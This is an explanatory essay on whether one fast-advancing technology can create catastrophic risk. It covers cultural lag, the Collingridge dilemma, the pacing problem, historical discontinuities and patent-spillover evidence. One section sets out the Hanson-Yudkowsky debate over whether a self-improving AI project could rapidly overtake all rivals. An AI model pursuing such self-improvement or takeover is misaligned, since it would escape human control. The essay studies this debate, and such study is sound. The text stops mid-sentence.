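# Can one technology become a catastrophic risk by advancing faster than the rest of knowledge?

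## What would it mean for a technology to outrun the rest of knowledge?

For about a century, sociologists, philosophers, economists and lawyers have asked in different ways whether one technology could become a catastrophic risk by advancing faster than the rest of knowledge. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm ranging from millions of deaths to human extinction. The rest of knowledge, or general knowledge, is the knowledge in all other fields, including the sciences that study a technology's effects and how to protect people against them.

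Almost everyone agrees that fields advance at different speeds. People disagree about how far apart they can get, whether the gap is dangerous, and whether the danger could ever become catastrophic. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. For example, television screens have improved enormously without threatening anyone's life.

Some writers find the way innovation works reassuring. Bhidé (2024), in *The boring truth about AI*, argues that most transformative technologies develop gradually and in many hands, and that legal and political safeguards adapt along with them. Another route to reassurance starts from the dependence of fields on one another, and it has four steps:

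1. Every innovation recombines earlier innovations, many of which come from other fields.
2. No field can therefore stay far ahead of the others, because it would run short of what they supply.
3. A technology becomes uncontrollably dangerous only when its field is far ahead of the others.
4. So a single fast-moving field is unlikely to produce an uncontrollable danger.

A phone, for example, depends on several fields. Its battery comes from electrochemistry, its screen from materials science, and its positioning from satellites and atomic clocks. Phone designers can improve the software quickly for a while, but if battery chemistry doesn't improve too, they reach a limit and have to wait for the chemists.

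This argument may be weak in two places. First, even if dependence on other fields means that no field can stay ahead forever, a lead of five years might be long enough to do the damage. Second, the step from recombination to keeping pace assumes that a field depends on what its neighbours are discovering now. It may instead depend on what they discovered decades ago, and could then go on combining those older discoveries for a long time while its neighbours produce nothing new.

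The opposing argument, in the same form:

1. Knowing how to build a powerful technology is separate from knowing what harm it may cause, and separate again from having rules able to control it.
2. The know-how can grow faster than the understanding and the rules, because people profit from it at once, while harms often show only after wide use.
3. Some technologies could become so powerful that one accident or one misuse would cause a catastrophe before anyone had understood the danger or put controls in place.
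4. So a single fast-moving field could cause a catastrophe.

"Ahead" means different things in the two arguments. In the reassuring one, it means ahead of other technologies. In the opposing one, it means ahead of understanding and control. A technology could be level with other technologies while all of them were ahead of understanding and control. The conclusions are also compatible, because a catastrophe with a one-in-fifty chance is unlikely, but most people would still want to do something about it.

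### Two gaps

A knowledge gap is the difference between what a technology can do and what people understand about how it works and what harm it may cause. Cars are an everyday example. Engineers understood the engine well, but Los Angeles was already full of cars when the chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s that exhaust gases were producing the city's photochemical smog.

A governance gap is the distance between what a technology can do and the rules and institutions able to control it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that traffic law in many states makes it a crime to leave a car unattended. The drafters of these laws had in mind a driver who walks away from the car, so the laws give no sensible guidance for a car that drives itself with nobody inside. Legislators can close this kind of gap quickly once they take it up, but other gaps are much harder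 to close.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the environmental law scholar Parson, distinguishes the knowledge needed to choose a response to a risk from the legal, political and managerial capacity needed to carry it out. A society can lack either one without lacking the other. Parson's examples of weak knowledge with strong control are civil aviation and civil nuclear power. Nobody can fully calculate how such complicated systems might fail, and the worst failures are so rare that most operators never see one. But the danger is concentrated in relatively few facilities or in highly standardised machines, competent organisations run them, engineers build in several layers of backup, and hardly anyone campaigns for laxer safety. Fatal air accidents have been falling for decades. Parson counts nuclear power as a success too, while granting that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 was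 a catastrophe locally (about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer) and that governments have yet to deal properly with waste and with the diversion of material to weapons.

Climate change is the reverse case. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and they had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before governments took it up. Coal-fired power in the United States is a less familiar example. Parson cites estimates that it caused 23,600 deaths from respiratory illness in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls were tightened. The harm was already understood in both years, but regulation was still catching up.

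Not every new technology opens a knowledge gap. A new machine often does harm in familiar ways, such as burning fuel or leaving a known chemical behind as waste, and regulators can then foresee much of the trouble. Parson thinks nearly all of the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists identified a new mechanism of harm, often in something already in wide use. He expects such discoveries to predict difficulty and delay better than a technology's newness does. If he is right, the speed of a field matters less than either argument assumes, and a good deal depends on whether the field can do harm through a mechanism nobody has identified.

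### Spillovers

A spillover is a benefit that research in one field brings to another field that did not pay for it. For example, chip makers developed faster processors to sell computers, and biologists got cheaper genome analysis as a result. Spillovers are the strongest support for the reassuring argument, because they mean that a leading field helps others advance.

However, it matters a great deal which work benefits. If faster chips help a laboratory redesign a microbe, biotechnology moves closer to computing, but people can also do more things whose consequences they may not understand. If the same chips instead help epidemiologists model how a redesigned microbe would spread, the knowledge gap narrows. A historian who recorded only how evenly technologies advanced would treat both cases alike, and could report that all fields were advancing at the same pace while the knowledge gap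 widened in every one of them.

There is some reason to expect discoveries to reach the laboratories developing a technology sooner than the epidemiologists studying its harms. Parson describes the benefits of innovation as typically anticipated, concrete, immediate and private, and the harms as typically unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. A firm that can sell a better product has a strong incentive to quickly adopt a discovery made elsewhere. There may be no one willing to pay for a study of the product's side effects, which may take years of exposure to become measurable. Public funding can change these incentives, however. Even if the harm were completely understood, the governance gap would remain until someone acted on that knowledge.

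### How the idea developed

The American sociologist William Ogburn brought the idea into social science in 1922 under the name cultural lag. He argued that machines, factories and other material things change first, and that the laws, customs and institutions for living with them change later, with a period of maladjustment in between. In American forest policy, one of his examples, loggers kept clearing land as though timber were endless, and Ogburn estimated that conservation came at least twenty-five years late. He often gave mundane explanations for these lags. Most state legislatures met only every two years, for example, and the people who needed a reform were seldom the ones who would have to pay for it.

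Ogburn accepted that innovation is recombination. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought that inventions accumulate roughly exponentially because a larger stock of existing elements allows more combinations, and that the spread of inventions from one area to another speeds this up. He still expected institutions to lag. So one can accept the first premise of the reassuring argument and reject its conclusion. On Ogburn's account, recombination is part of why technology is so hard to keep up with.

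Ogburn's weak point was measurement. We can't say that a law arrived twenty-five years late without saying when it should have arrived, and Ogburn conceded that in some of his cases this was more a matter of opinion than of fact. Critics attacked the concept as subjective. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, it lasted as long as it did partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial, and it then faded, apart from a brief revival when atomic power arrived. Any talk of a governance gap today is open to the same charge of subjectivity, since a claim that rules have fallen behind includes a judgement about which rules a technology needs.

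The philosopher Hans Jonas was concerned more with foresight than with institutions. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) argued that for most of history human power had a short reach. A plough or a fishing net left the earth and the sea much as they were, so a decent person needed no expert forecast to act well. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and into the lives of later generations, and some are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each new action takes place in an unprecedented situation, where experience is a poor guide. Jonas concluded that "predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge which nourishes our power to act", and that people therefore have a duty both to find out more and to admit what they do not know. He offered no measurements to support his reasoning. His claim that foresight can never match the scale of action is also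 stronger than it needs to be, since regulators have often used familiar chemistry to foresee what an unfamiliar machine would emit.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, treated the problem as one of timing, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Early on, designs are still shifting, and the effects of a technology depend on products and habits that do not yet exist. Later the effects are visible, but firms, workers and customers rely on the technology and will defend it. A technology therefore has a knowledge gap when it is young and a governance gap when it is old. The practical question is whether there is a period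 in between when people know enough and can still act.

In its strongest form, the dilemma would make all control futile, which Parson thinks history plainly refutes. Collingridge did not believe it either. His remedy was to keep technologies flexible and the damage from mistakes small, so that societies could learn by trial and error. That is sensible advice for most technologies, but it assumes that people can survive and correct their errors, which the opposing argument denies for a technology capable of catastrophe. Parson attaches a similar condition to the successes he cites, since letting controls lag and then catch up works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime.

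Lawyers call the governance gap the "pacing problem", which the law professor Gary Marchant describes in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, credits the best statement of it to Larry Downes, who wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Downes's statement is better read as a slogan. Taken literally, it implies that the gap grows without limit, but many technologies stop improving exponentially, and legislatures sometimes make large changes all at once after a disaster.

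Some of the delay is also deliberate. Regulators often wait for better information because, as the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out, a technology they rush to regulate may fizzle out, or they may regulate the wrong thing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns of panicked rules that overreach, and of "ossification", in which procedure so burdens an agency that it cannot or will not update its rules. A hasty rule can thus leave a new governance gap a few years later. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies the pacing problem to robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, and observes that public institutions have to notice and interpret a technology's effects before they can respond. A good part of the apparent delay in lawmaking may therefore be time spent understanding those effects.

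### What evidence would bear on each premise

The easiest claim to check is that innovations recombine earlier ones. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) used the codes that the US Patent Office assigns to the technologies in each patent to study how much invention has relied on combination. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) tested a model of repeated combination on historical data from three domains and found that technologies do come from combinations of existing ones. The claim looks fairly safe. The further claim that many of the parts come from other fields needs separate evidence about how far ideas spread between fields.

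Long records of performance are the evidence for judging the premise that no field can stay far ahead. If fields depend on each other tightly, their rates of improvement should cluster, and a leading field should slow down when the fields it relies on do. Large differences in those rates that persist for decades would count against the premise, as would sudden jumps equal to many years of earlier progress.

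The premise that a technology must be ahead of other fields to be dangerous could be disproved by one technology that was no more advanced than its neighbours but did uncontrollable harm in a way nobody suspected. Smog is only a partial counterexample, because although the car of 1950 was not far ahead of its time, smog proved controllable once chemists had explained it.

Testing the claim that capability outpaces understanding and rules requires dates. The number of years between a technology's wide use and the discovery of its harm roughly measures the knowledge gap, and the number of years from that discovery to effective controls roughly measures the governance gap. This approach avoids some of Ogburn's difficulty, because it is easier to agree on when a harm was discovered than on when a reform was due.

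Evidence is scarcest for harm on a catastrophic scale, because a good safety record is weak evidence about very rare events. If a disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a two in three chance of going forty years without one. Researchers have to rely instead on near misses, expert estimates and the physical limits of what a technology could do. Nuclear weapons have the longest record of such evidence.

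## Do advances come in small steps spread over many fields?

The reassuring argument starts from the claim that every innovation recombines earlier ones, many of them from other fields. Patent records support the part about recombination. But an inventor could still get far ahead of every rival by combining two old ideas. People who find the claim reassuring usually also believe that advances come in small steps taken by a great many people.

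### Many hands

Bhidé makes the stronger claim in his Project Syndicate op-ed *The New Emperor's Old Clothes*. He writes that steam engines, aeroplanes, computers, mobile phones, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines all evolved through a "protracted, massively multiplayer game" that nobody could direct from above. He draws on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who argued that important technologies do not appear suddenly. Someone has an idea that works badly, and others then spend years discovering unexpected problems and working around them. For example, the Wright brothers first flew a few hundred feet in 1903, but nobody flew non-stop across the Atlantic until 1919.

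The slow pace matters to Bhidé because it gives institutions time to respond. Courts settle disputes about a new technology case by case, and police forces and legislatures adapt to the crimes it makes possible. He grants that armies and criminals have used nearly every major technology, but he thinks advanced societies have contained the damage.

He allows one exception, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb very quickly because the American government feared that Germany would get there first. This exception weakens his case more than he admits, because if a frightened government with enough money can compress the process into a few years, then slowness comes from how people normally fund and organise research, which they can change. Another problem is that anyone who draws up a list of technologies like his today lives in a world that survived everything on it. When Bhidé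 applies his view to recent AI, he relies a good deal on his own disappointing trials of chatbots, which began in December 2022 and are poor evidence about later systems.

### Lumpy and smooth progress

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks progress is usually a stream of small gains with an occasional bigger one. He calls progress "lumpy" if a few large advances supply most of the gains. He argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thought a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

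Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers use tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself and repeats this loop until it can undercut most industries on Earth. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hardly anyone has had a better head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that the outcome would have been much different even if Engelbart could have seen modern software. He wrote that tools also need "thousands of small insights", which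 usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning one round makes it easier to win the next. They shrink when information leaks to rivals. They also shrink when competitors buy inputs from each other, because the winner's suppliers then gain too.

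Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that researches the future of AI, Hanson considered a technology that will take two centuries on average. If the technology depends on one big discovery, it could arrive at any time, with a 1 in 200 chance each year. If it depends on many small advances, it will take two centuries, give or take perhaps 10 per cent.

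A simple model shows why. Suppose researchers must complete *n* steps one after another, and each step has a constant chance of being completed per unit of time and takes 200/*n* years on average. The whole sequence takes 200 years on average whatever *n* is, but the standard deviation is 200/√*n* years. It falls from 200 years with one step, which makes the date almost unpredictable, to 20 years with 100 steps. As Hanson acknowledges, having many steps only helps people predict the date if they know roughly how many remain.

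Hanson cites as evidence records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He also thinks that big ideas rarely work without many small matching ideas, and that the wait for those makes progress steadier.

Most of this concerns rival teams, and it doesn't fully apply to fields. If ten chip makers copy each other's improvements every month, none of them leads for long, but chip making can still advance much faster than housebuilding. A field can get ahead without any large single advance if its people make small ones more often than people in other fields.

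### The citation test

About ten years after the debate, Hanson proposed a way to measure lumpiness. Researchers tend to cite important papers more often than minor ones. So if a field advances in unusually large lumps, an unusually large share of its citations should go to a few papers.

Hanson relied on an analysis in *Science* in which researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field averaging 25 therefore counted the same as one with 4 in a field averaging 2. After this adjustment, most disciplines followed nearly the same curve, with many papers below the average and a few far above it. Hanson expected recent machine learning papers to follow it too, and said a clear departure could change his mind. In the interview with AI Impacts, he added that even mathematics, which people often think of as a few powerful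 results, has the same distribution.

But if citations look the same in every subject, including mathematics, perhaps they don't measure lumpiness at all. Hanson considered a version of this objection, in which citations depend on how an advance ranks within its field and not on how large it is. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of attention whether it was a revolution or a modest improvement. He thought this would be surprising and asked for evidence, but he also suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

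According to the same analysis in *Science*, researchers are more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited. That habit could produce similar curves in all fields, regardless of how big their discoveries were.

The test also can't show whether one field is advancing faster than another, because dividing by each field's average removes any difference in overall pace. Two fields could have identical curves even if one doubled its capabilities every year and the other every century.

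### Insight and self-improvement

Yudkowsky thinks advances can depart from the usual pattern of small steps spread over many fields. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes several sources of sudden change. In a cascade, one improvement makes others possible. He guesses that in human evolution, getting better at modelling other people's minds helped our ancestors model their own, which made further improvements possible. In a cycle, completing a process causes more of the same process. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many other problems easier to solve.

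A system that improves itself would combine these. In the debate, Yudkowsky emphasised how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. Better software helped Engelbart's programmers somewhat but did not change their brains, whereas an AI system that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to design. Hanson answered that he did not see why AI systems would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools do.

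Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence. This program learned the board game Go without using human games or anything else people had worked out about Go, and it became stronger than earlier programs. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. By 2019 he was willing to call AlphaGo, the earlier version, a lump, but he thought it was in line with those of the previous seventy years of computing.

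Hanson is right that a single case is weak evidence about typical progress. But the risk of catastrophe depends on the rare large advances, so we learn little about that risk by showing that most advances are small. Similarly, the typical earthquake is nearly irrelevant to someone designing a dam, who needs to know about the largest one it may face.

In *AI Risk Again*, his March 2023 restatement, Hanson grants that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation. But he notes that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that large parts of the world grew together in each case. For one small AI project to overtake all its rivals, it would have to keep its key innovation from them throughout the takeover, and its system would have to be far better than them at almost everything important. He accepts that this is logically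 possible but thinks it is very far from past experience. He also expects the next transition to take about a decade, which would leave time to notice problems.

Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast of a decade. The gains were also shared unevenly, since the other human species disappeared and farmers displaced most hunter-gatherers. Hanson's argument is about a takeover by one small project, so it is less reassuring about a dangerous technology that hundreds of organisations develop at the same speed.

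### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts looked through the history of technology for discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps in performance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs.

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, then studied cases for which it could find data. Because it was looking for jumps, its figures give at best an upper limit on how common jumps are in general.

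To convert a jump into years, they took the gain since the last record, divided it by the earlier yearly rate of progress, and subtracted the years that had actually passed:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a record stood at 600 units, progress had been 2 units a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years had passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Where progress had been exponential, the researchers used the exponential trend. They counted jumps of more than 10 years, and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new record was clearly outside it.

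Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than 10 years, and 15 had a large jump. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
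| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | At least 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
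| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, are one of the clearer cases of a sudden advance. Physicists discovered the first in 1911 and then found others that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1986 they found a new kind of ceramic that superconducted at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, close to the maximum that theory had seemed to allow. The next year a related material reached more than 90 degrees. At the earlier rate, that gain of nearly 60 degrees would have taken about 140 years.

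The sizes of some other jumps depend heavily on the measure or trend chosen. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the jump for the *Great Eastern* shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13 if one expects ship sizes to follow the accelerating curve that warships had been following.

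On average, 14 per cent of the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. So even in a collection chosen for its jumps, most progress came in other ways, which is good evidence for Bhidé and Hanson's view. Some famous inventions also had less abrupt effects than their reputations suggest. For example, the researchers found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, because deaths were already falling quickly. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about 4 of the 50 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust jump, and suspected that even this was too many.

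Still, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought. Large jumps in even a few per cent of technologies would matter if one of those technologies could cause a catastrophe.

### How small steps can produce a jump

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can suddenly have a large effect. Ocean liners had been getting faster for about eighty years. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Their average speed of 106 knots was a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

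Aeroplanes had become fast gradually, however. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of a liner in 1909. If it could have crossed an ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a discontinuity. But it couldn't, so it had no effect on the record. Over the next sixteen years engineers improved both speed and range. When the range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed for the crossing, all the accumulated gains in speed entered the record at once.

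The same thing can happen when a technology is useless until all its parts work. A bridge that is 99 per cent complete carries no traffic. A comment on Hanson's post about citations applies this to the first atomic bomb, where many small improvements added nothing to the explosive yield until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

Small improvements to parts that already work fairly well can also make a large difference to the whole. Suppose a process has 20 stages, all of which must succeed, and they succeed or fail independently. If each stage works 80 per cent of the time, the whole process works about 1 per cent of the time. If each stage works 95 per cent of the time, the process works 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it works 82 per cent of the time. A user would see the process go from almost always failing to usually working, even though engineers working on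 any one stage would have seen only modest progress.

Hanson's account of human origins is similar. He told AI Impacts that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, with modest improvements in abilities such as watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements. In his view, these improvements together passed a threshold at which people could accumulate culture, and humans then advanced rapidly. So Hanson accepts that small changes once had an enormous effect, even though he thinks nearly all innovation is small.

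This weakens the link between small steps and safety. If a technology needs parts from many fields, the last part may come from a field that nobody concerned with the technology is watching, so the jump may be a surprise. But Grace points out that anyone who had followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted before 1957 that the speed of attack would jump. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean at all. People can use gradual progress to foresee a jump if they watch the parts and know what the parts will do when combined.

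### Small steps, leads and danger

This evidence gives good support to the claim that most innovation comes in small steps, but much less to the claim that those steps come from many fields. Hanson's citation curves do not show where ideas came from, and AI Impacts compared each technology with its own past. Neither can show how tightly fields are linked, so neither can show that a leading field will soon be unable to advance until the others catch up.

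AI Impacts' trends do show that a technology's rate of progress can change dramatically. Grace found at least one sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The brightest artificial light improved by about half a per cent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90 per cent a year for 65 years, mostly through lasers. At that rate, a technology improves about six hundredfold in a decade, even without a sudden jump. But rapid progress can also stop, as it did after the pyramid builders, when nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

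How often progress jumps also depends on what one measures. Grace found that single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, jumped much more often than other measures, with an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend against 0.7. This fits Bhidé's view that useful progress is gradual, since usefulness depends on many features at once, though harm may depend on only one. Atomic bombs were an enormous jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

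None of this tests the claim that a technology becomes uncontrollably dangerous only when its field is far ahead of the others. A discontinuity is a jump relative to a technology's own past. It may coincide with a lead over other fields, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the harm the technology could do or could prevent it. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it mainly harmed its investors and several crew members who died in a boiler explosion. Ordinary cars, by contrast, caused the smog in Los Angeles.

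## How closely are the growth rates of different fields linked?

If phone makers have to wait for battery chemists, progress in phones should speed up and slow down with progress in battery chemistry. The reassuring argument assumes that technologies in general are linked this way. Economists have tested this mostly with patents, which usually cite earlier related patents and are sorted by technology. Researchers can therefore count how often one field cites another and check whether the two fields then grow together.

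A field is upstream of another if it supplies knowledge to that field, and downstream if it builds on that field's knowledge. Battery chemistry, for example, is upstream of phone design.

### Predicting one field's patents from another's

Models of economic growth have usually assumed one of two extremes. Either all fields draw on a common pool of knowledge, so that an advance anywhere helps every field equally, or each field builds only on its own past. The reassuring argument would be well supported in the first case, but in the second nothing would stop one field from advancing far ahead of the others.

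Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, tested which extreme is closer to the truth with 1.8 million US patents from the years 1975 to 2004. The US Patent Office divided these into 484 classes, which researchers group into 36 subcategories such as "Drugs" and "Organic Compounds". For each pair of fields, the three economists used citations from 1975 to 1994 to work out how often patents in one field cite a patent in the other when it is one year old, two years old, and so on up to ten. They then predicted patenting from 1995 onwards:

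expected patents in field *j* in year *t* = sum, over every other field *k* and every age *a* from 1 to 10, of (rate at which *j* cites patents from *k* that are *a* years old) × (patents in *k* in year *t* − *a*)

Suppose the average chemistry patent has received 0.2 citations from drug patents at age three. Then 1,000 chemistry patents from 1994 add 200 to the expected number of drug patents in 1997. The main version of the calculation leaves out a field's citations to itself, because a field's past can predict its future for reasons unrelated to spillovers, such as steady government funding.

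The fields "Nuclear & X-rays" and "Chemicals: Coating" illustrate the pattern. They produced patents at similar rates between 1975 and 1984. The nuclear field drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, and the coating field drew a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next decade, patenting grew much faster in those chemical technologies than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, the coating field grew twice as much as the nuclear field.

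Across all the subcategories, upstream patenting explained 55 per cent of the variation in patenting from 1995 to 2004. That figure is high partly because large fields tend to stay large and to have large neighbours. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for each field's usual size and for the ups and downs common to all fields, upstream patenting explained 14 per cent of the remaining variation. The lower figure is the relevant one here because the reassuring argument is about fields speeding up and slowing down together. Upstream fields clearly matter, but most of the variation in a field's patenting around its usual level has other causes.

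The result did not depend on any single subcategory, but it did require including at least some of the computer and communication fields. Much of it may therefore reflect a single historical boom in those fields.

### How far ideas travel

Most citations to a patent come from its own field. Among the citations that a patent receives one year after its invention, 62 per cent come from the same class and 81 per cent from the same broad category, of which there are only six. After ten years these shares have fallen to 51 and 75 per cent, so ideas spread to other fields, but slowly.

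Acemoglu and colleagues also measured how much each field gains from closely and distantly related fields. For each field, they divided the fields it cited into the ten it cited most, the next ten, and the rest. When the top ten produced enough patents to raise a field's expected patenting by 10 per cent, its actual patenting was about 3 per cent higher. Neither the next ten nor the rest had an effect distinguishable from zero. The links between fields therefore fall between the two extremes, with each field building on itself and a handful of others.

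The official classification often puts these close neighbours in different broad categories. Nearly half of a class's citations to its top ten go to a different category from its own. Drug makers, for example, draw heavily on organic chemistry, which is in another category. *Technology networks* (2017), which maps links among 121 patent classes, similarly reports that inventions can create as many connections between the main sections of the classification as within them. So spillovers can easily cross official boundaries and still reach only a few fields.

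Agriculture is a good example. In *Adjacent Knowledge is Useful*, Clancy describes a study in which he and three other economists traced the ideas behind about 50,000 US agricultural patents granted between 1976 and 2016, in areas from veterinary medicine to tractors. They looked at which patents and scientific journals these inventions cited. They also searched for phrases that became common in agricultural patents only after 1996, and checked whether other fields had used them earlier. One was "pyrimethamine", a drug name that often appeared in patents for human medicine before it spread to veterinary ones.

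Most of the knowledge came from outside agriculture, except for patents on plants, which mainly cited other agricultural research. But the outside sources were close to agriculture. The scientific citations went mostly to biology and chemistry, even though many more journals covered other subjects. Most of the borrowed technological ideas came from firms that already had some agricultural patents, although such firms were a minority.

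We can't tell from patents whether people fail to use distant knowledge because it is useless to them or because they never come across it. Clancy also describes an experiment that helps separate these explanations. In 2011, researchers at an American medical school attended a symposium whose organisers assigned them to rooms at random and gave them badges that recorded who talked to whom. Of the people they met, researchers were most likely to write papers with, cite, or take up topics from those whose work overlapped moderately with their own over the next six years. People with very little in common gained less, even though they had met. However, they all worked in the life sciences, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a chemist might learn from an astronomer.

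If knowledge travels mainly between neighbouring fields, a group of them could advance quickly together and leave the rest behind. For example, chip makers, programmers and network engineers could keep giving each other new ideas for decades while toxicology barely advanced. The reassuring argument depends on slow fields holding back fast ones, which can happen only if the fast fields draw on the slow ones.

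Very large advances may be an exception. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) cites earlier research showing that breakthroughs tend to combine unrelated kinds of knowledge, while related knowledge is associated with a higher rate of ordinary invention. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether large advances spread in the way they found for patents in general. This gap in the evidence is unfortunate because people worried about catastrophe care most about large advances.

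### Spillovers or shared causes?

Two fields can grow together without helping each other. A rise in military spending, for instance, might pay for more research on both radar and rocket fuel. Acemoglu and colleagues checked for this by testing whether growth in downstream fields also predicted growth upstream. If a shared boom were the cause, prediction should work about equally well in both directions. They found that nearly all the predictive power came from growth in the upstream fields.

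*Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2023) studies 36 million patents from more than 40 patent authorities. It uses tax changes that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. If a tax break leads to more inventions in one field, and patenting later rises in the fields that build on it, spillovers are a more likely explanation than a boom that happened to affect both. Liu and Ma found that fields responded to earlier inventions in the fields they build on, but not to those in the fields that build on them. Knowledge also passed much more strongly between fields that cite each other than between industries that buy each other's products. The results could still be misleading if a tax break directly helped both fields at once, but this is the best evidence that the links are causal.

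The benefit a field gets from invention in nearby fields doesn't necessarily last. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues compared the wording of 6.5 million US patents to measure how close 128 fields are to one another. They found that a burst of invention in nearby fields raised a field's own output within about five years, but the effect then disappeared, so a field needs new ideas from its neighbours to keep benefiting. Stronger connections to other fields across the network took longer to help, but the benefit lasted longer.

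Links between fields have also become stronger over time. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth* (2025) measures spillovers between science and practical know-how from 1660 to 1779. Taken together, technical fields such as navigation, farming and scientific instrument-making had no clear effect on scientific innovation until about 1740, and a clear positive effect afterwards. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues found that modern fields, too, have responded to such bursts only in the most recent decades of their 1976–2021 data. The reassuring argument is therefore probably more accurate today than it would have been in the seventeenth century.

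### An equation for linked growth

To find out how far apart linked fields can get, we need a model of how they grow. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) built one in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* and tested it on nearly ten million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017, in about 650 fields. They mapped citations between fields from 1947, when good citation records begin.

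They first tested whether a field grows faster when the fields it cites do. For each field, they averaged the growth of the other fields it cites, giving more weight to those it cites more. A field's own growth was clearly correlated with this average over periods of one, five and ten years. When they reconnected the citations at random a thousand times, the correlation fell to about zero. The correlation therefore depends on which fields a field cites, and can't simply come from all fields growing at once.

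Their model describes how quickly a field *i* produces new knowledge:

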